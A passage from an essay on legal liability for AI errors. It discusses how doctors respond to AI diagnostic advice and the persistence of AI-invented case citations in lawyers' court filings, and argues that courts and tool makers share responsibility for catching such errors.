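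The students in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues were much harder to sway, and rejected ChatGPT's diagnosis about 85 per cent of the time, possibly because they had already committed to an answer. Bo and colleagues also had their participants answer first, because they think people who see the advice alongside the question have less incentive to engage with it and may over-rely on it. A hospital could set up its software so that doctors enter a provisional diagnosis before they see the AI's. But the trials differed in too many other ways to show that this would work, and doctors who always stick to their first opinion will also reject good advice.

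These results give courts a reason to ask more of a developer that wants to rely on doctors to catch errors. A list of weaknesses sent to a hospital shows what the doctors could have known, but not whether they can catch the errors. The developer could test this by giving a few dozen doctors the tool, its warnings and some cases with known mistakes, then tell hospitals how many mistakes the doctors missed. Good results would be strong evidence that relying on doctors was reasonable.

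### Lawyers

Warnings should protect lawyers more easily than other professionals, because lawyers can readily check whether a case exists. They have also had plenty of warning. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which became notorious in 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues write in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) that lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known AI could fabricate anything. That excuse has become much harder to sustain since 2024, because the American Bar Association and several state bars have directed lawyers to understand the technology's limits before using it for clients.

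Even so, invented citations have kept appearing. Restrepo and colleagues mention a brief in Colorado with nearly 30 defective citations and a murder case in Australia in which a senior barrister had to apologise to the court. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases worldwide. Blanchard and colleagues report that it held 1,434 cases by 14 May 2026. They take the continuing cases as a sign that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip.

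That may be right, but the count can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they have prepared with AI. 1,434 would be about one in 700 if the number were 1 million, and about one in 14,000 if it were 20 million. The total also leaves out every invented case that no judge or opponent noticed, and it doesn't separate lawyers' filings from those of people representing themselves.

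The number of court filings that cite cases invented by AI could rise even if the warnings to lawyers were working. If lawyers prepared ten times as many filings with AI as before, and warnings halved the share that cited invented cases, the number citing them would still grow fivefold. To judge the warnings, someone would have to take a random sample of filings from before and after the bar associations issued their guidance, look up every citation, and estimate how many of the filings had involved AI.

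The cases show that some lawyers skip a check that takes minutes, even though a judge may punish them for it. A court shouldn't assume that a warned professional will always verify, particularly when verification is harder than looking up a case name. Some courts have stopped relying on the lawyer alone. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas now requires anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. The disclosure alerts the judge and the opposing lawyer, who has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

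The company that sells the research tool could do more than any of them, because software can look up each citation in a database of real decisions before the lawyer sees the draft. A company that knew of more than a thousand cases of invented material and still left busy lawyers to check every citation by hand would struggle to show the reasonable reliance that *Webb* requires.
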